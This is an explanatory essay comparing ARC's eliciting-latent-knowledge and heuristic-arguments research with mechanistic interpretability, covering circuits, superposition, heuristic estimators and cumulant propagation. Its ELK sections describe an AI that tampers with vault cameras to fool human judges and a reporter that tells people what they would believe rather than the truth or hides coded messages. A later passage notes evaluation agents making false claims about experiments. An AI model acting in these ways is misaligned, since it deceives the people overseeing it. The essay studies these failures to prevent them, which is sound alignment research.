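# ARC's heuristic arguments and latent-knowledge research compared with mechanistic interpretability

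## Two research traditions and the terms they use

Mechanistic interpretability researchers examine the numbers inside a trained neural network to learn how it computes its outputs. A training procedure adjusts millions or billions of these numbers until the network does well on its examples, so engineers end up with a working program they cannot read. Since 2020, some researchers have taken networks apart by hand through circuit analysis, which means finding the parts that produce a behaviour and describing what each one does. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose mission is to align future machine learning systems with human interests, has a related aim and pursues it through mathematics. It tries to define what an explanation of a network's behaviour is, precisely enough for a computer to use one.

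ARC wants such explanations because testing a model on examples leaves gaps. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) lists three: risks of very low probability, unfamiliar kinds of input, and models that give an answer for an unexpected reason.

Curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, illustrate the difference between the two approaches. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) examines how a simple curve detector in an early layer feeds a more refined one in a later layer. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects the two, with one weight for each relative position in the image. When the grid is displayed as a picture, the positive weights form a curve. The early neuron raises the later neuron's activation when it fires along that curve, and early neurons tuned to the opposite orientation lower it. A person looking at the grid can see how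 the later neuron detects curves.

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* draws a different lesson from the same circuit. The 25 weights do not strictly prove that the early neuron drives the later one, because some other neuron (an "anti-early curve detector") might cancel its effect. Circuit analysts reasonably assume that no such neuron exists until somebody finds one. ARC wants to turn that kind of assumption into a calculation. It hopes to produce an algorithm that takes in a description of a network's structure and returns a number, such as how often a model produces a catastrophic output. The description may be as large and unreadable as the network itself, since no human has to understand it. ARC's *Competing with sampling* says that nearly all other interpretability research aims at a partial, human understanding, while ARC aims at "full, algorithmic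 understanding".

### Weights, activations, features and circuits

An artificial neuron multiplies each of the previous layer's outputs x₁, …, xₙ by a weight, then adds the products and a constant: z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b. In networks like InceptionV1, it then outputs z if z is positive and zero otherwise, a function called ReLU. This output is the neuron's activation. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed and only the activations change from input to input.

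In Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, David Bau, who studies the insides of networks at Northeastern University, describes training as strengthening connections when the network gets an answer right and weakening them when it gets one wrong, billions of times. The pattern of firing that an input produces in a layer of the trained network is the network's representation of that input. This pattern is a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron in the layer.

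Olah and colleagues use "feature" to mean a direction in a layer's activation space, which is a weighted combination of the layer's neurons and often just one neuron. They contend that most features correspond to a property of the input that a person could describe, such as a curve or a floppy ear. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them.

They give seven arguments that the curve detectors detect curves. First, they generated images that make a neuron fire as strongly as possible, and these images were curves. Three more arguments use classic methods of visual neuroscience: they collected the photographs that excite the neuron most, tested it on artificial curves, and rotated pictures until it stopped firing and a neighbouring neuron fired instead. The other three are based on the circuit. They found a curve-detecting procedure in the incoming weights, checked that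 the later neurons which use the detectors respond to curved things, and built a replacement by setting all its weights by hand. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out that reconstruction in detail in *Curve Circuits*.

Mechanistic interpretability takes its standard of evidence from the natural sciences. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when an experimenter edits its weights, so experiments can disprove a wrong account. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that a statement about a circuit covers far less than a statement about the whole model, but they hope that, with enough effort, statements about whole models can be broken down into statements about circuits. Researchers who aim to explain an entire network, and not only to produce findings that help with a particular task, call their programme ambitious interpretability.

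### Superposition, sparse autoencoders and interventions

Many neurons have more than one meaning. One neuron in InceptionV1 fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They make circuits hard to read because if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible links between meanings.

The usual explanation is superposition. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that overlaps slightly with the others. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions but for exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones, and the overlap does little harm so long as few features are present at once. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a tiny network to study the effect. Bereska and Gavves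 (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, summarise its two steps:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The matrix W compresses a list x of, say, five features into two neurons h, and a second step is meant to recover the list from h. The network can represent more features in the same two neurons when each feature is rarer.

Polysemanticity is an observation and superposition a hypothesis about its cause, as *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* stresses. Neurons could be polysemantic without superposition, for instance if features lay along perpendicular directions that didn't line up with single neurons. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* who helped popularize the superposition hypothesis and now works at the company Goodfire, challenged it, arguing that the field had misread its best-known evidence. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already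 Clean'* reports that, on his new reading, the cat-and-car neuron responds to pointed, V-shaped outlines and also fires for flames and fox faces. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, answered that Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose and that the essay is "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Analysts still need a way to separate features unless Cammarata is right, in which case they can go back to reading single neurons.

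The most common tool for that job is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It turns each activation vector a into a much longer list of numbers f₁, f₂, …, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds a as the sum f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each d is a fixed direction. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises non-zero entries. The researcher then labels each direction by looking at which inputs activate it. The method assumes that activations are sums of a few meaningful directions. Claflin doubts this in *Feature Integration Spaces*, partly because the learned directions often remain polysemantic.

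A label is still only a guess based on correlation. Bau distinguishes the information a network holds from what the network uses it for. Researchers study the use by intervening on the network. In an ablation, the experimenter switches a part off, typically by setting its activation to zero or to its average value, and runs the model again. Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic explains in O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World* that if a part does what the researcher thinks it does, turning it off should stop the behaviour.

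Activation patching is more selective than ablation. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs, perhaps "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", copies one activation from the first run into the second, and checks whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. If it does, that activation carries some of the information that distinguishes France from Italy. Ablating the same activation might show only that the model needs it for something, perhaps for producing grammatical English.

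### What ARC means by an explanation

ARC's vocabulary comes from probability. Take a single neuron and ask for its average activation over all inputs. Its weighted sum z has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which an estimator can work out from the weights if it treats the neuron's inputs as uncorrelated. If it also treats z as following a bell curve, the average activation after the ReLU step is

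μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ the area under it to the left. With μ = 0 and σ = 1 the answer is about 0.40, and nobody has run the network on a single input. Now suppose that somebody points out an anti-early curve detector, whose contribution partly cancels the early detector's and so halves σ. The estimate falls to 0.20.

ARC uses the term "heuristic explanation" for an argument that estimates a quantity by assuming no structure beyond what someone has pointed out, and that revises the estimate when someone points out more. Such an argument starts from the presumption of independence, which treats the average of a product as the product of the averages until there is evidence of a correlation.

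Christiano and colleagues sort the neighbouring methods by two properties. A formal proof is final, and a machine can check it. Interpretability's conclusions are uncertain and open to revision, but people can understand them. A formal heuristic argument would be open to revision, like interpretability's conclusions, and a machine could check it, like a proof. ARC later described its work as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, which fits this scheme well, though ARC proposes to give up the "human understandable" half of interpretability.

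The two traditions use the word "mechanistic" differently. Circuit analysts use it for work that concerns a network's internal mechanism. ARC uses it for estimates that follow from the network's structure and never from the assumption that unseen cases resemble seen ones. In an example from *Competing with sampling*, a network takes n-bit inputs, the best structural argument so far suggests an average output of 0, and the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs checked. A statistician would estimate an average near 1. A mechanistic estimator with no structural reason to connect those 100 inputs to the rest has to answer 100/2ⁿ, which is close to 0 for large n. Much circuit analysis is not mechanistic by this standard, since an ablation experiment on a few hundred sentences generalises from a sample. ARC concedes that it has no formal definition of the term.

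The two groups also judge their ideas differently. Circuit analysts make a claim about an actual network and test it on that network. ARC rejects a proposed algorithm as soon as its researchers can tell a plausible story in which it eventually fails, so it discards most candidates before anyone implements them. ARC acknowledges that this method may miss strategies that would work thanks to some helpful structure in real networks.

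### A short chronology

Circuits work in its present form began in March 2020 with *Zoom In*, and the detailed study of the curve circuit followed in 2021. In December of that year, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) set out the problem from which ARC's research programme grew: how to train a model to report what it knows rather than what a human would believe. *Toy Models of Superposition* came out in September 2022. Two months later ARC published *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, its first full statement of heuristic arguments, and around the same time it proposed using them to detect when a model reaches a familiar output by an unfamiliar mechanism. ARC dropped many of the approaches in the 2021 report at this stage, and it lists most of them as alternatives it no longer pursues.

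In 2025 ARC adopted a narrower, more easily measured goal of estimating a network's average output more accurately than random sampling does with the same amount of computation. Its guiding conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that with suitable advice about the network's structure, some mechanistic estimate always does at least as well as sampling. In a 2026 overview, ARC still treats this as central and adds that the advice should come from watching structure form during training.

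In 2022, researchers at a third organisation, the AI safety and security nonprofit Redwood Research, devised causal scrubbing, a procedure for testing whether a proposed circuit explanation is right. Redwood now concentrates on AI systems that might act against their developers' interests.

### Four ways the traditions could be related

Circuit analysis influenced ARC if ARC would have defined explanation differently without it, and ARC influenced circuit analysts if they would have worked differently without ARC. Similarities between the two bodies of work cannot settle whether either happened, because they can have other causes.

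The most direct connection is borrowing, where one side builds on a method or result from the other. Evidence of borrowing is reused code, a citation at the point where the work relies on the borrowed piece, or an author's statement that an idea came from the other tradition. It should be possible to name what would fail without the borrowed piece. A mention in an introduction or a reproduced picture is not enough. ARC's copy of the curve-detector figure shows that ARC's researchers had read the circuits work and found it a useful illustration, but they could have made the same point with another example.

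Two groups may also resemble each other because both drew on a common source. The evidence for this should date from before either group published, and could be a text that both cite for the same idea or a researcher who worked with both. Personal contact alone is weak evidence. ARC's announcement of its 2021 report thanks Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, for helpful discussions. This shows that the two organisations were talking, but not which ideas passed between them or in which direction.

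A shared test problem is a weaker connection. Both traditions might analyse the same small network or task with their own tools, without either changing its methods because of the other. This connection is easy to establish because papers name the models they study. It is also useful because two explanations of the same network can be compared by how much they explain and what resources they require, which a comparison of the traditions' stated aims can't show.

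Independent convergence, in which both traditions arrive at the same idea without any influence between them, is the hardest to show because it requires evidence that no influence occurred. That evidence must include dates that rule out copying, separate chains of citation, and a motive on each side that would have led to the idea anyway. The match must also be specific, such as the same formula or the same counterexample, and shared use of the words "explanation" and "mechanistic" is not enough. A missing citation is weak evidence of independence when the researchers thank each other in print.

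## The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

ARC's interest in explanation grew out of a thought experiment. In their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues imagine a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with more sensors and actuators than any person could learn to operate. The owners train an AI to run it. One part of this AI, the predictor, takes in the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. The AI runs many sequences through the predictor and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to a human judge.

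The judge sees the same footage whether a plan keeps the diamond safe, swaps it for a fake, or feeds the camera a false picture, so any of these plans can look good. Extra cameras would help only until the AI found a plan that fooled all of them. However, the predictor could hardly have forecast the false picture without representing the tampering somewhere in its computation. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means getting the AI to report such facts.

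Christiano and colleagues do not formally define knowledge. Roughly, they count a model as knowing a fact if some feature of its computation reliably tracks the fact and the model does better in training because of it. They keep to plain questions, such as whether the diamond is still in the room, that anyone who understood the situation would answer the same way.

### Why the labels cannot separate two reporters

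The obvious approach is to give the predictor a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions in ordinary language. People can't label the hard cases reliably, so they train the reporter on easy ones, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can spot any tampering. They hope it will also answer honestly in the hard cases.

To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human judge each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram whose nodes stand for facts and whose arrows show which facts depend on which. The two nets have different nodes. The human's might have a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack", while the predictor's might have a node for what is at each point in space.

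A direct translator works out the value of each human node from the predictor's nodes. It finds the diamond among those points and converts its coordinates into "inside a robber's pack". A human simulator uses only the actions and the footage from the predictor to work out what a person who saw them would conclude. If the robber leaves a perfect fake, the simulator answers that the diamond is safe, while the translator answers that it is gone.

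The two reporters give identical answers to the training questions, because people chose questions on which their own beliefs were correct. Both reporters therefore have the same loss, the error score that training reduces, and nothing in the data favours the honest one. If people confidently mislabelled even one question, the simulator would have the lower loss because it would reproduce their mistake.

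### The builder and the breaker

ARC's researchers look for a solution by playing a game. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker describes a world in which that strategy could produce a bad reporter. The world can be unlikely as long as it is possible, but the failure must be unambiguous. This means the model gives a plainly wrong answer even though it understands the question and has the knowledge to answer correctly. The builder can object that the breaker's description is inconsistent. If the objection fails, the builder starts again.

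The builder might begin with better labels, by having the person who operates the vault also label the footage. She stages a break-in using a software flaw that an onlooker wouldn't think of, so a reporter that simulates the onlooker gets the answer wrong. The breaker replies with a reporter that checks for every flaw a human could think of. This reporter matches her labels but still misses an attack that exploits physics no human knows. AI assistants could teach people some of that physics. But the predictor learned by gradient descent, the automatic adjustment of its weights, which may acquire some knowledge far more easily than anyone can explain it.

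The builder can instead penalise bad reporters for how they work. Training then minimises

L(θ) + λR(θ),

where θ stands for the reporter's weights, L is its error on the labelled questions, R measures some property the builder dislikes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Since the translator and the simulator have the same L, training prefers whichever has the smaller R.

Let the penalty R be the reporter's complexity, measured by the length of its description. The simulator must contain a whole human model of the world, while the translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones, so the penalty seems to favour the honest translator. The breaker responds by making the predictor bigger, which leaves the simulator the same size but makes the dictionary grow, with no obvious limit.

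Christiano and colleagues work this out for a world that runs on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor models every cell. The people see only how many cells are alive in each 1000 × 1000 block, and they think in terms of objects that move or flicker. The translator must store the exact pattern of cells behind each object, so its description grows in proportion to the pattern's size. The simulator needs only the rules for how objects behave, and its description grows more slowly. Once the objects are large enough, the penalty selects the simulator.

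Now let R be computation time. The simulator must reason through the human model from scratch for each question, whereas the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. This choice of R is harder to break. If the predictor has 10¹³ nodes, the translator might have to consult a great many of them, but the simulator's task could grow too, because inference in a rich model of the world is sometimes intractable. The breaker also has to assume that the training questions never require such hard inference. Neither reporter could read an encrypted message, for example, so a question about one would not favour either. Christiano and colleagues left open whether a clever dataset could give the translator a lasting advantage.

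A variant penalises reporters for relying on things the predictor computes late, because the simulator needs the footage, which the predictor computes last. The breaker imagines a robber who first rigs the camera perfectly and then decides whether to steal, so the human's future belief is settled before the diamond's fate is. A reporter that answers as soon as either is settled will call the diamond safe.

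### The prize contest

In January and February 2022 ARC invited outsiders to play the builder. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and awards totalling $274,000, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. A proposal won a prize if it survived every counterexample ARC had already listed. The winning proposals fell into six families, and ARC then described new counterexamples to them.

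| Proposal | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that help another AI, for instance to guess the predictor's activations | The reporter hides a code in details that people cannot check |
| Penalise answers that jump when the predictor's state changes slightly | Honest answers may jump too: adding "not" to a stored sentence is a small change of state and a large change in the world |
| Penalise reliance on many of the predictor's activations | It may take fewer activations to settle what a person will believe than what is true |
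| Compress the predictor's state so that it answers questions but does not reveal the footage | An efficient compression could work out a person's likely beliefs and store those |
| Use the reporter to edit the predictor's state, then check that its other answers stay plausible | The reporter treats a small edit as a message about which story to tell |
| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | A predictor may acquire a wholly new way of predicting, for which simulation is simpler than translation |

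Most entries explored ideas that ARC had already considered. This could mean ARC had surveyed the problem well, or that entrants started with the same ideas because they had read the same long report.

Christiano had put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. In April 2022 his co-author Mark Xu, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), still thought a full solution was plausible and put the chance at maybe one in three. Xu wrote that after about nine months of work they had mostly ruled out a "simple trick" but had not found a fundamental obstacle.

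In a review of the report posted under the Alignment Research Center's announcement, one contestant questioned the insistence on the worst case. It seemed more natural to the contestant to rank proposals by how much they reduce the risk than to discard each one at its first counterexample. Christiano and colleagues had argued that a method that works on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, leaving no time to find another. They were less strict about emergencies. If they had to cope with a powerful AI at short notice, they would train many different reporters and distrust any plan that even one of them flagged.

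### What interpretability would have to deliver

Interpretability seems to avoid the reliance on labels, because researchers who understood how the predictor makes its forecasts could read off what it knows. In the simplest case that Christiano and colleagues consider, a single neuron represents whether there is a diamond in the room, and people look at that neuron. Training would also handle this case, since a reporter restricted to a few neurons could find the same one. Researchers would still have to rule out that the neuron means "a human thinks there is a diamond", perhaps by examining how it relates to other neurons.

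In the hard cases, a familiar concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the network's internals, possibly more complicated than the predictor itself. An interpretation that flexible can show the structure researchers hoped to find even when the network doesn't contain it. Researchers would therefore need a rule for choosing between rival interpretations. Christiano and colleagues expect such a rule to combine consistency checks with judgements about which interpretation describes structure that isn't there. A complete rule would be a plausible solution to ELK, and could be used either as a training loss or as "a recipe for automated interpretability". Without one, nobody knows whether methods that work on today's models will work on stronger ones.

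A predictor may also use concepts that humans lack. According to the report, researchers recognise some structures in large language models but fail to recognise many others, and some of the computation may have no short explanation. An account written for people would leave those parts out.

Christiano and colleagues accept some of this gap. Suppose that Bob, asked for a random number, answers "7" because tiny machines in his brain nudged a neuron. "Chance" is an acceptable explanation, because people have no better model of why he picked 7. But if Bob says that Paris is the capital of France because a machine is operating his neurons, "he learned it at school" is false. An explanation may leave the alien mechanism undescribed, but it has to reveal that the familiar one isn't at work. ARC later applied this idea to detecting sensor tampering. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research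 Institute, also quoted by Astral Codex Ten, doubts that a reporter could meet even this standard. He expects an AI's capabilities to jump at some point, and a reporter that had worked until then might quickly become unable to read the AI's concepts.

Christiano and colleagues still think interpretability could help in several ways. It might make ELK easy in practice if the worst case never arises. It might also reduce the risk of deceptive alignment in weaker AIs, which could then help with the harder problem. And people may be able to understand a model of the world that they could never have discovered. The report compares this to aliens giving us the code of the simulation we live in. Finding the part that corresponds to everyday objects might take years, while working out the code through ordinary science would have taken tens of thousands of years. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*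 is less hopeful. It finds no plausible story in which the field lets people supervise superhuman models whose actions they don't understand, though it still calls the work a reasonable bet for some resources.

### Does ELK collapse into automated interpretability?

One argument is that ELK is really one of two other problems, automating science or automating mechanistic interpretability, and that researchers should choose the latter. In this argument, which borrows from logic, the labelled answers are sentences and the reporter is a dictionary that links words like "diamond" to parts of the predictor. Training searches for a dictionary that makes the sentences true, but many different dictionaries can do this. One might link "diamond" to the predictor's representation of eggs, if that fits the labels.

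Gödel's completeness theorem implies that every consistent set of first-order sentences is true under some interpretation, and logicians have procedures for constructing one. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a false dictionary exists for any particular finite network, but a larger network provides more material for building one. So a reporter may be useless even if it always reports accurately what its dictionary yields, because the dictionary may be false.

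One remedy is to reward the reporter for answers that are actually true of the vault. The reporter then has to discover facts for itself, which amounts to automating science and makes the predictor's knowledge almost irrelevant. The other is to train the reporter to take account of the predictor's internal structure, as interpretability experts do. People would ask the reporter about specified parts of the network, starting with small ones and moving to larger ones, and grade its answers against the experts' interpretations. They would also track each concept from the moment it appears in training.

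The diagnosis is sound, and Christiano and colleagues largely share it, since they call interpretability and training a reporter "extremely closely related" approaches to ELK. But the remedy is vulnerable to their original counterexample. A reporter graded on experts' readings can learn to predict what an expert would say. That answer may well be correct for a small circuit, but it can be wrong for a large one built from concepts the expert lacks, and the reporter will still be graded well for giving it. Such a reporter is still a human simulator, though it simulates a better-informed human. Models trained to answer questions about activations, like those in *Activation Oracles*, raise the same doubt wherever nobody can check the answers.

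Attempts to automate interpretability research have met a milder form of this difficulty. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that by 2025 AI agents could run the experiments, and the bottleneck had become reviewing and trusting their work. Evaluation agents were also unreliable, and sometimes made claims about ablation studies that the code contradicted. A false claim about an experiment is much easier to catch than a false dictionary, because someone can read the code. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* predicts progress on automated interpretability if results can be verified automatically, but warns that naive automation may help only with safety problems that have a well-specified objective, which ELK lacks.

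ARC wants a mathematical account of explanation to help tell the direct translator from the simulator. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues proposed asking why a reporter's answers are consistent with each other. People expect a diamond that is in the room after 10 minutes to be there after 11, and both reporters' answers will respect this. One could confirm this by running the model on many inputs, but a much shorter explanation would be available if one neuron stood for each fact and a large weight connected them. The direct translator would be consistent because it exposes structure that the predictor already has, and the simulator because it searches for stories that people find consistent. A training procedure that could tell these reasons apart could reject the simulator without asking any expert. Christiano and colleagues called this probably their most exciting approach but admitted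 that they couldn't yet say what a "reason" is.

So ELK reduces to automated interpretability if "interpretability" includes a test of correctness, which nobody yet has. How much the test is needed depends on how long the dictionary is in real networks. If familiar concepts sit in a few neurons or along simple directions, a probe or a careful analyst may find them, and researchers inspired by ELK have since used probes to look for them. If the dictionary is longer than the network, no expert could check it by reading, and a reporter trained on experts would miss what they miss.

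## Heuristic arguments as a mathematical account of explanation

Telling the direct translator from the human simulator requires a definition of the reason for a behaviour. In their 2022 paper, Christiano and colleagues start from the two standard ways of learning about a program: running it and proving things about it. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 on each of 1,000 random inputs. This is strong evidence that it nearly always outputs 1, but it doesn't explain why. A scrambled copy of the circuit that nobody could decipher would give the same results. A short proof is more like an explanation, because it has to identify the features of the circuit that force the output to be 1. It also shows how someone could alter the circuit without changing that behaviour.

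### Why proof is too strict a standard

ARC nevertheless considers proofs unworkable for large networks. The parts of a network interact in many ways, most of them incidental to the behaviour in question, and a proof has to bound the effect of every one. Suppose a neuron receives 10,000 incidental contributions, each of size 0.001. If nothing more is provable about them, the proof must allow for all 10,000 pushing in the same direction, which adds up to 10. But if their signs are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 0.1 in size. Shorter proofs gave looser guarantees even for a tiny transformer that picks out the largest of several numbers.

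The curve circuit has the same problem. To rule out the "anti-early curve detector", a proof would have to bound the contribution of every other neuron that feeds the later neuron.

It is also hard to prove that something lacks structure. If we treat the digits of pi as random, we estimate that one in ten is a zero, and nobody seriously expects another answer. Eurasia Review's *Pi* (2026) reports that every possible 13-digit sequence appears within the first 294.4 trillion digits. Yet mathematicians still only suspect, and have not proved, that pi is normal, meaning that every block of digits appears as often as it would in a random sequence. Similarly, a large network probably contains many pairs of parts that are unrelated, even though no proof of this exists.

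### The presumption of independence

Where a proof is missing, heuristic explanations fall back on the presumption of independence, which in symbols is

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y],

where E stands for the average. For two events, this means multiplying their probabilities. Christiano and colleagues took the rule from mathematical practice, not from interpretability, and they credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating it in essentially this form in 2012.

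Tao's example was twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. A number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are treated as independent, there should be about N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs up to N. This estimate changes as people notice connections between the two events. For instance, if x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Together, all the known connections raise the original estimate by about 30%.

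The same rule predicts, with probability 1, that there are infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 1. That prediction has to be dropped once somebody notices that one of the two numbers must be even. A probability of 1 in a heuristic argument accounts for chance but not for connections that nobody has noticed.

Some connections are much harder to spot. The rule predicts that a³ + b³ = c³ has a few solutions in positive whole numbers, but it has none. A search up to a million would hardly have exposed the error, because under the rule such a search has about a 5% chance of finding nothing. The explanation is an algebraic identity that turns any solution into larger ones. Every large solution arises from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all.

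Christiano and colleagues suspect that this is typical, and that when a heuristic estimate fails, someone has nearly always overlooked an argument. They sampled Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and judged that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously because, without a formal definition, they could have been too easily convinced.

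### Heuristic estimators

A heuristic estimator would turn this way of reasoning into an algorithm. Its counterpart in ordinary mathematics is a proof verifier, a program that checks whether a proposed proof of a statement is valid. The estimator takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₘ, and returns a numerical estimate of Y, written G(Y | π₁, …, πₘ). It doesn't search for arguments itself. Unlike a verifier, it gives an answer even when it has no arguments. It accepts several arguments because any single one may be incomplete.

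The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* (2024) gives a simple example. Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, …, √120. With no arguments, each digit counts as 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. Adding an argument that computes the digit for √101, which is 5, raises the estimate to 90.5. Adding a second for √102, whose digit is 4, brings it back to 90. After twenty such arguments, one for each digit, the estimate is exact.

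Christiano and colleagues ask six things of an estimator:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Constants | The estimate of a constant is that constant |
| Linearity | The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y |
| Respect for proofs | Any proof that X ≥ 0 has a counterpart argument that keeps the estimate of X from going below 0, whatever other arguments are present |
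| Irrelevant arguments | An argument that has no bearing on X leaves the estimate of X unchanged |
| Repetition and order | Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing |
| Presumption of independence | If no argument relates X to Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates |

ARC doesn't require every argument to improve the estimate, because even a perfect reasoner couldn't achieve that. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum starts at 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C both happen to be −1, the true sum is −1, so a valid argument has moved the estimate further from the true sum.

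Someone can deliberately skew a heuristic estimate by presenting only the true arguments that point one way. For certain infinite sums, they can push the estimate as high or as low as they like without running out of arguments. Adding an opponent who argues the other side doesn't fix this in general. An estimate based on arguments from an untrusted source would therefore have to account for how the source chose them, which the definition of an estimator doesn't allow.

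The paper's main open problem is to find an efficient estimator that accepts valid arguments and isn't misled by spurious ones. Each test case consists of a quantity, an informal argument about it, and the value μ that the argument supports. An estimator passes if there is a formal version of the argument that keeps its estimate close to μ, even when an adversary adds misleading arguments. Because an estimator could pass any fixed set of cases using memorised answers, Christiano and colleagues planned to keep a private set for testing. They knew of no estimator that had all six properties.

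### A circuit worked by hand

Small Boolean circuits show what an estimator has to do. Take three random bits z₁, z₂ and z₃, and let

u = z₁ OR z₂, v = z₂ OR z₃, w = z₁ XOR z₃,

a = u AND w, b = v AND w, output = a XOR b,

where XOR gives 1 when its two inputs differ. How often is the output 1?

Assuming every gate's inputs are independent, u and v are each 1 with probability 3/4, and w is 1 with probability 1/2. Then a and b are each 1 with probability 3/8, and they differ with probability 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 = 30/64, or about 0.47. The true probability is 2/8, since only the inputs 100 and 001 produce a 1. Christiano and colleagues present a circuit with the same estimate and true value.

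Now suppose we notice that a and b share the input w, so the output can be 1 only if w is 1 and u differs from v. If u and v are independent, they differ with probability 3/8, and the estimate becomes 1/2 × 3/8 ≈ 0.19. But u and v share z₂, so they differ only when z₂ is 0 and z₁ differs from z₃. That has probability 1/4, and the estimate falls to 1/2 × 1/4 ≈ 0.13, which is further from the true value. Finally, w is 1 exactly when z₁ differs from z₃, so multiplying by 1/2 counts the same condition twice. Removing that factor gives exactly 1/4.

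### Carrying a distribution through a network

When the gates add and multiply real numbers, treating the inputs to each gate as independent becomes mean propagation, which moves from the circuit's inputs to its output, adding means at each sum and multiplying them at each product. Adding means is exact, but multiplying them often isn't, because the factors can be correlated. For example, if z₁ and z₂ are independent standard normal variables, mean propagation estimates the mean of (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂) as 0 × 1 = 0. The true mean is 1, because z₂ appears in both factors.

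Covariance propagation also tracks how each pair of quantities varies together. It estimates the mean of a product as E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y), which gives the correct 0 + 1 = 1 here. But later gates may depend on how the product varies with a third quantity, and that can't be calculated from means and covariances alone. To estimate it, the method assumes that all the quantities jointly follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve.

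Cumulants extend the idea to larger groups. The first cumulant of a quantity is its mean, and the cumulant of a pair is its covariance. The cumulant of three quantities is whatever part of E[XYZ] the means and covariances leave unexplained:

κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X]

Cumulants of three or more quantities are zero for a Gaussian. Cumulant propagation tracks some of them and presumes that the rest are zero. An argument here is a list of the cumulants to track, which gives "pointing out structure" an exact meaning.

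Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, apply the method to neural networks with random weights. They start from the distribution of the inputs and update its cumulants at every step. Multiplying by a layer's weight matrix W turns the means μ into Wμ and the covariances Σ into WΣWᵀ, and higher cumulants follow a similar rule. The activation function is harder to handle, so they approximate it with the first few terms of a Hermite expansion, a series of polynomials suited to bell-curve inputs. Their estimate of the expected output is the first cumulant after the final step.

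A network with three neurons shows the effect. The input z follows the standard bell curve, the hidden neurons are h₁ = ReLU(z) and h₂ = ReLU(−z), and the output is ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1). Each hidden neuron has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. If they were uncorrelated, their sum would have a mean of 0.80 and a variance of 0.68, and the formula for the average of a ReLU neuron with a bell-curve input would give an average output of 0.24. But the hidden neurons are never active together, so their covariance is −0.16 and the variance of the sum is 0.36, which lowers the estimate to 0.15. The true average is 0.17. The remaining error arises because h₁ + h₂ doesn't follow a bell curve, and the higher cumulants measure that departure.

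The method can go wrong in a wide network if applied naively. The covariance between two different neurons shrinks as the network gets wider, so the later terms of the series soon become negligible. A neuron's covariance with itself, its variance, doesn't shrink, so those terms still matter for it. Wu and colleagues had to treat such repeated neurons separately, and when they removed this correction and a related one, the error stopped falling with width. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants sometimes made the estimates worse. Their guarantees cover only networks with random weights, not the networks that interpretability researchers study.

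Christiano and colleagues had already found a more basic fault. Let X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, with Cov(X, Y) = Cov(Y, Z) = 0.9, and suppose that nobody has tracked Cov(X, Z). The method sets it to zero and then estimates

E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2.

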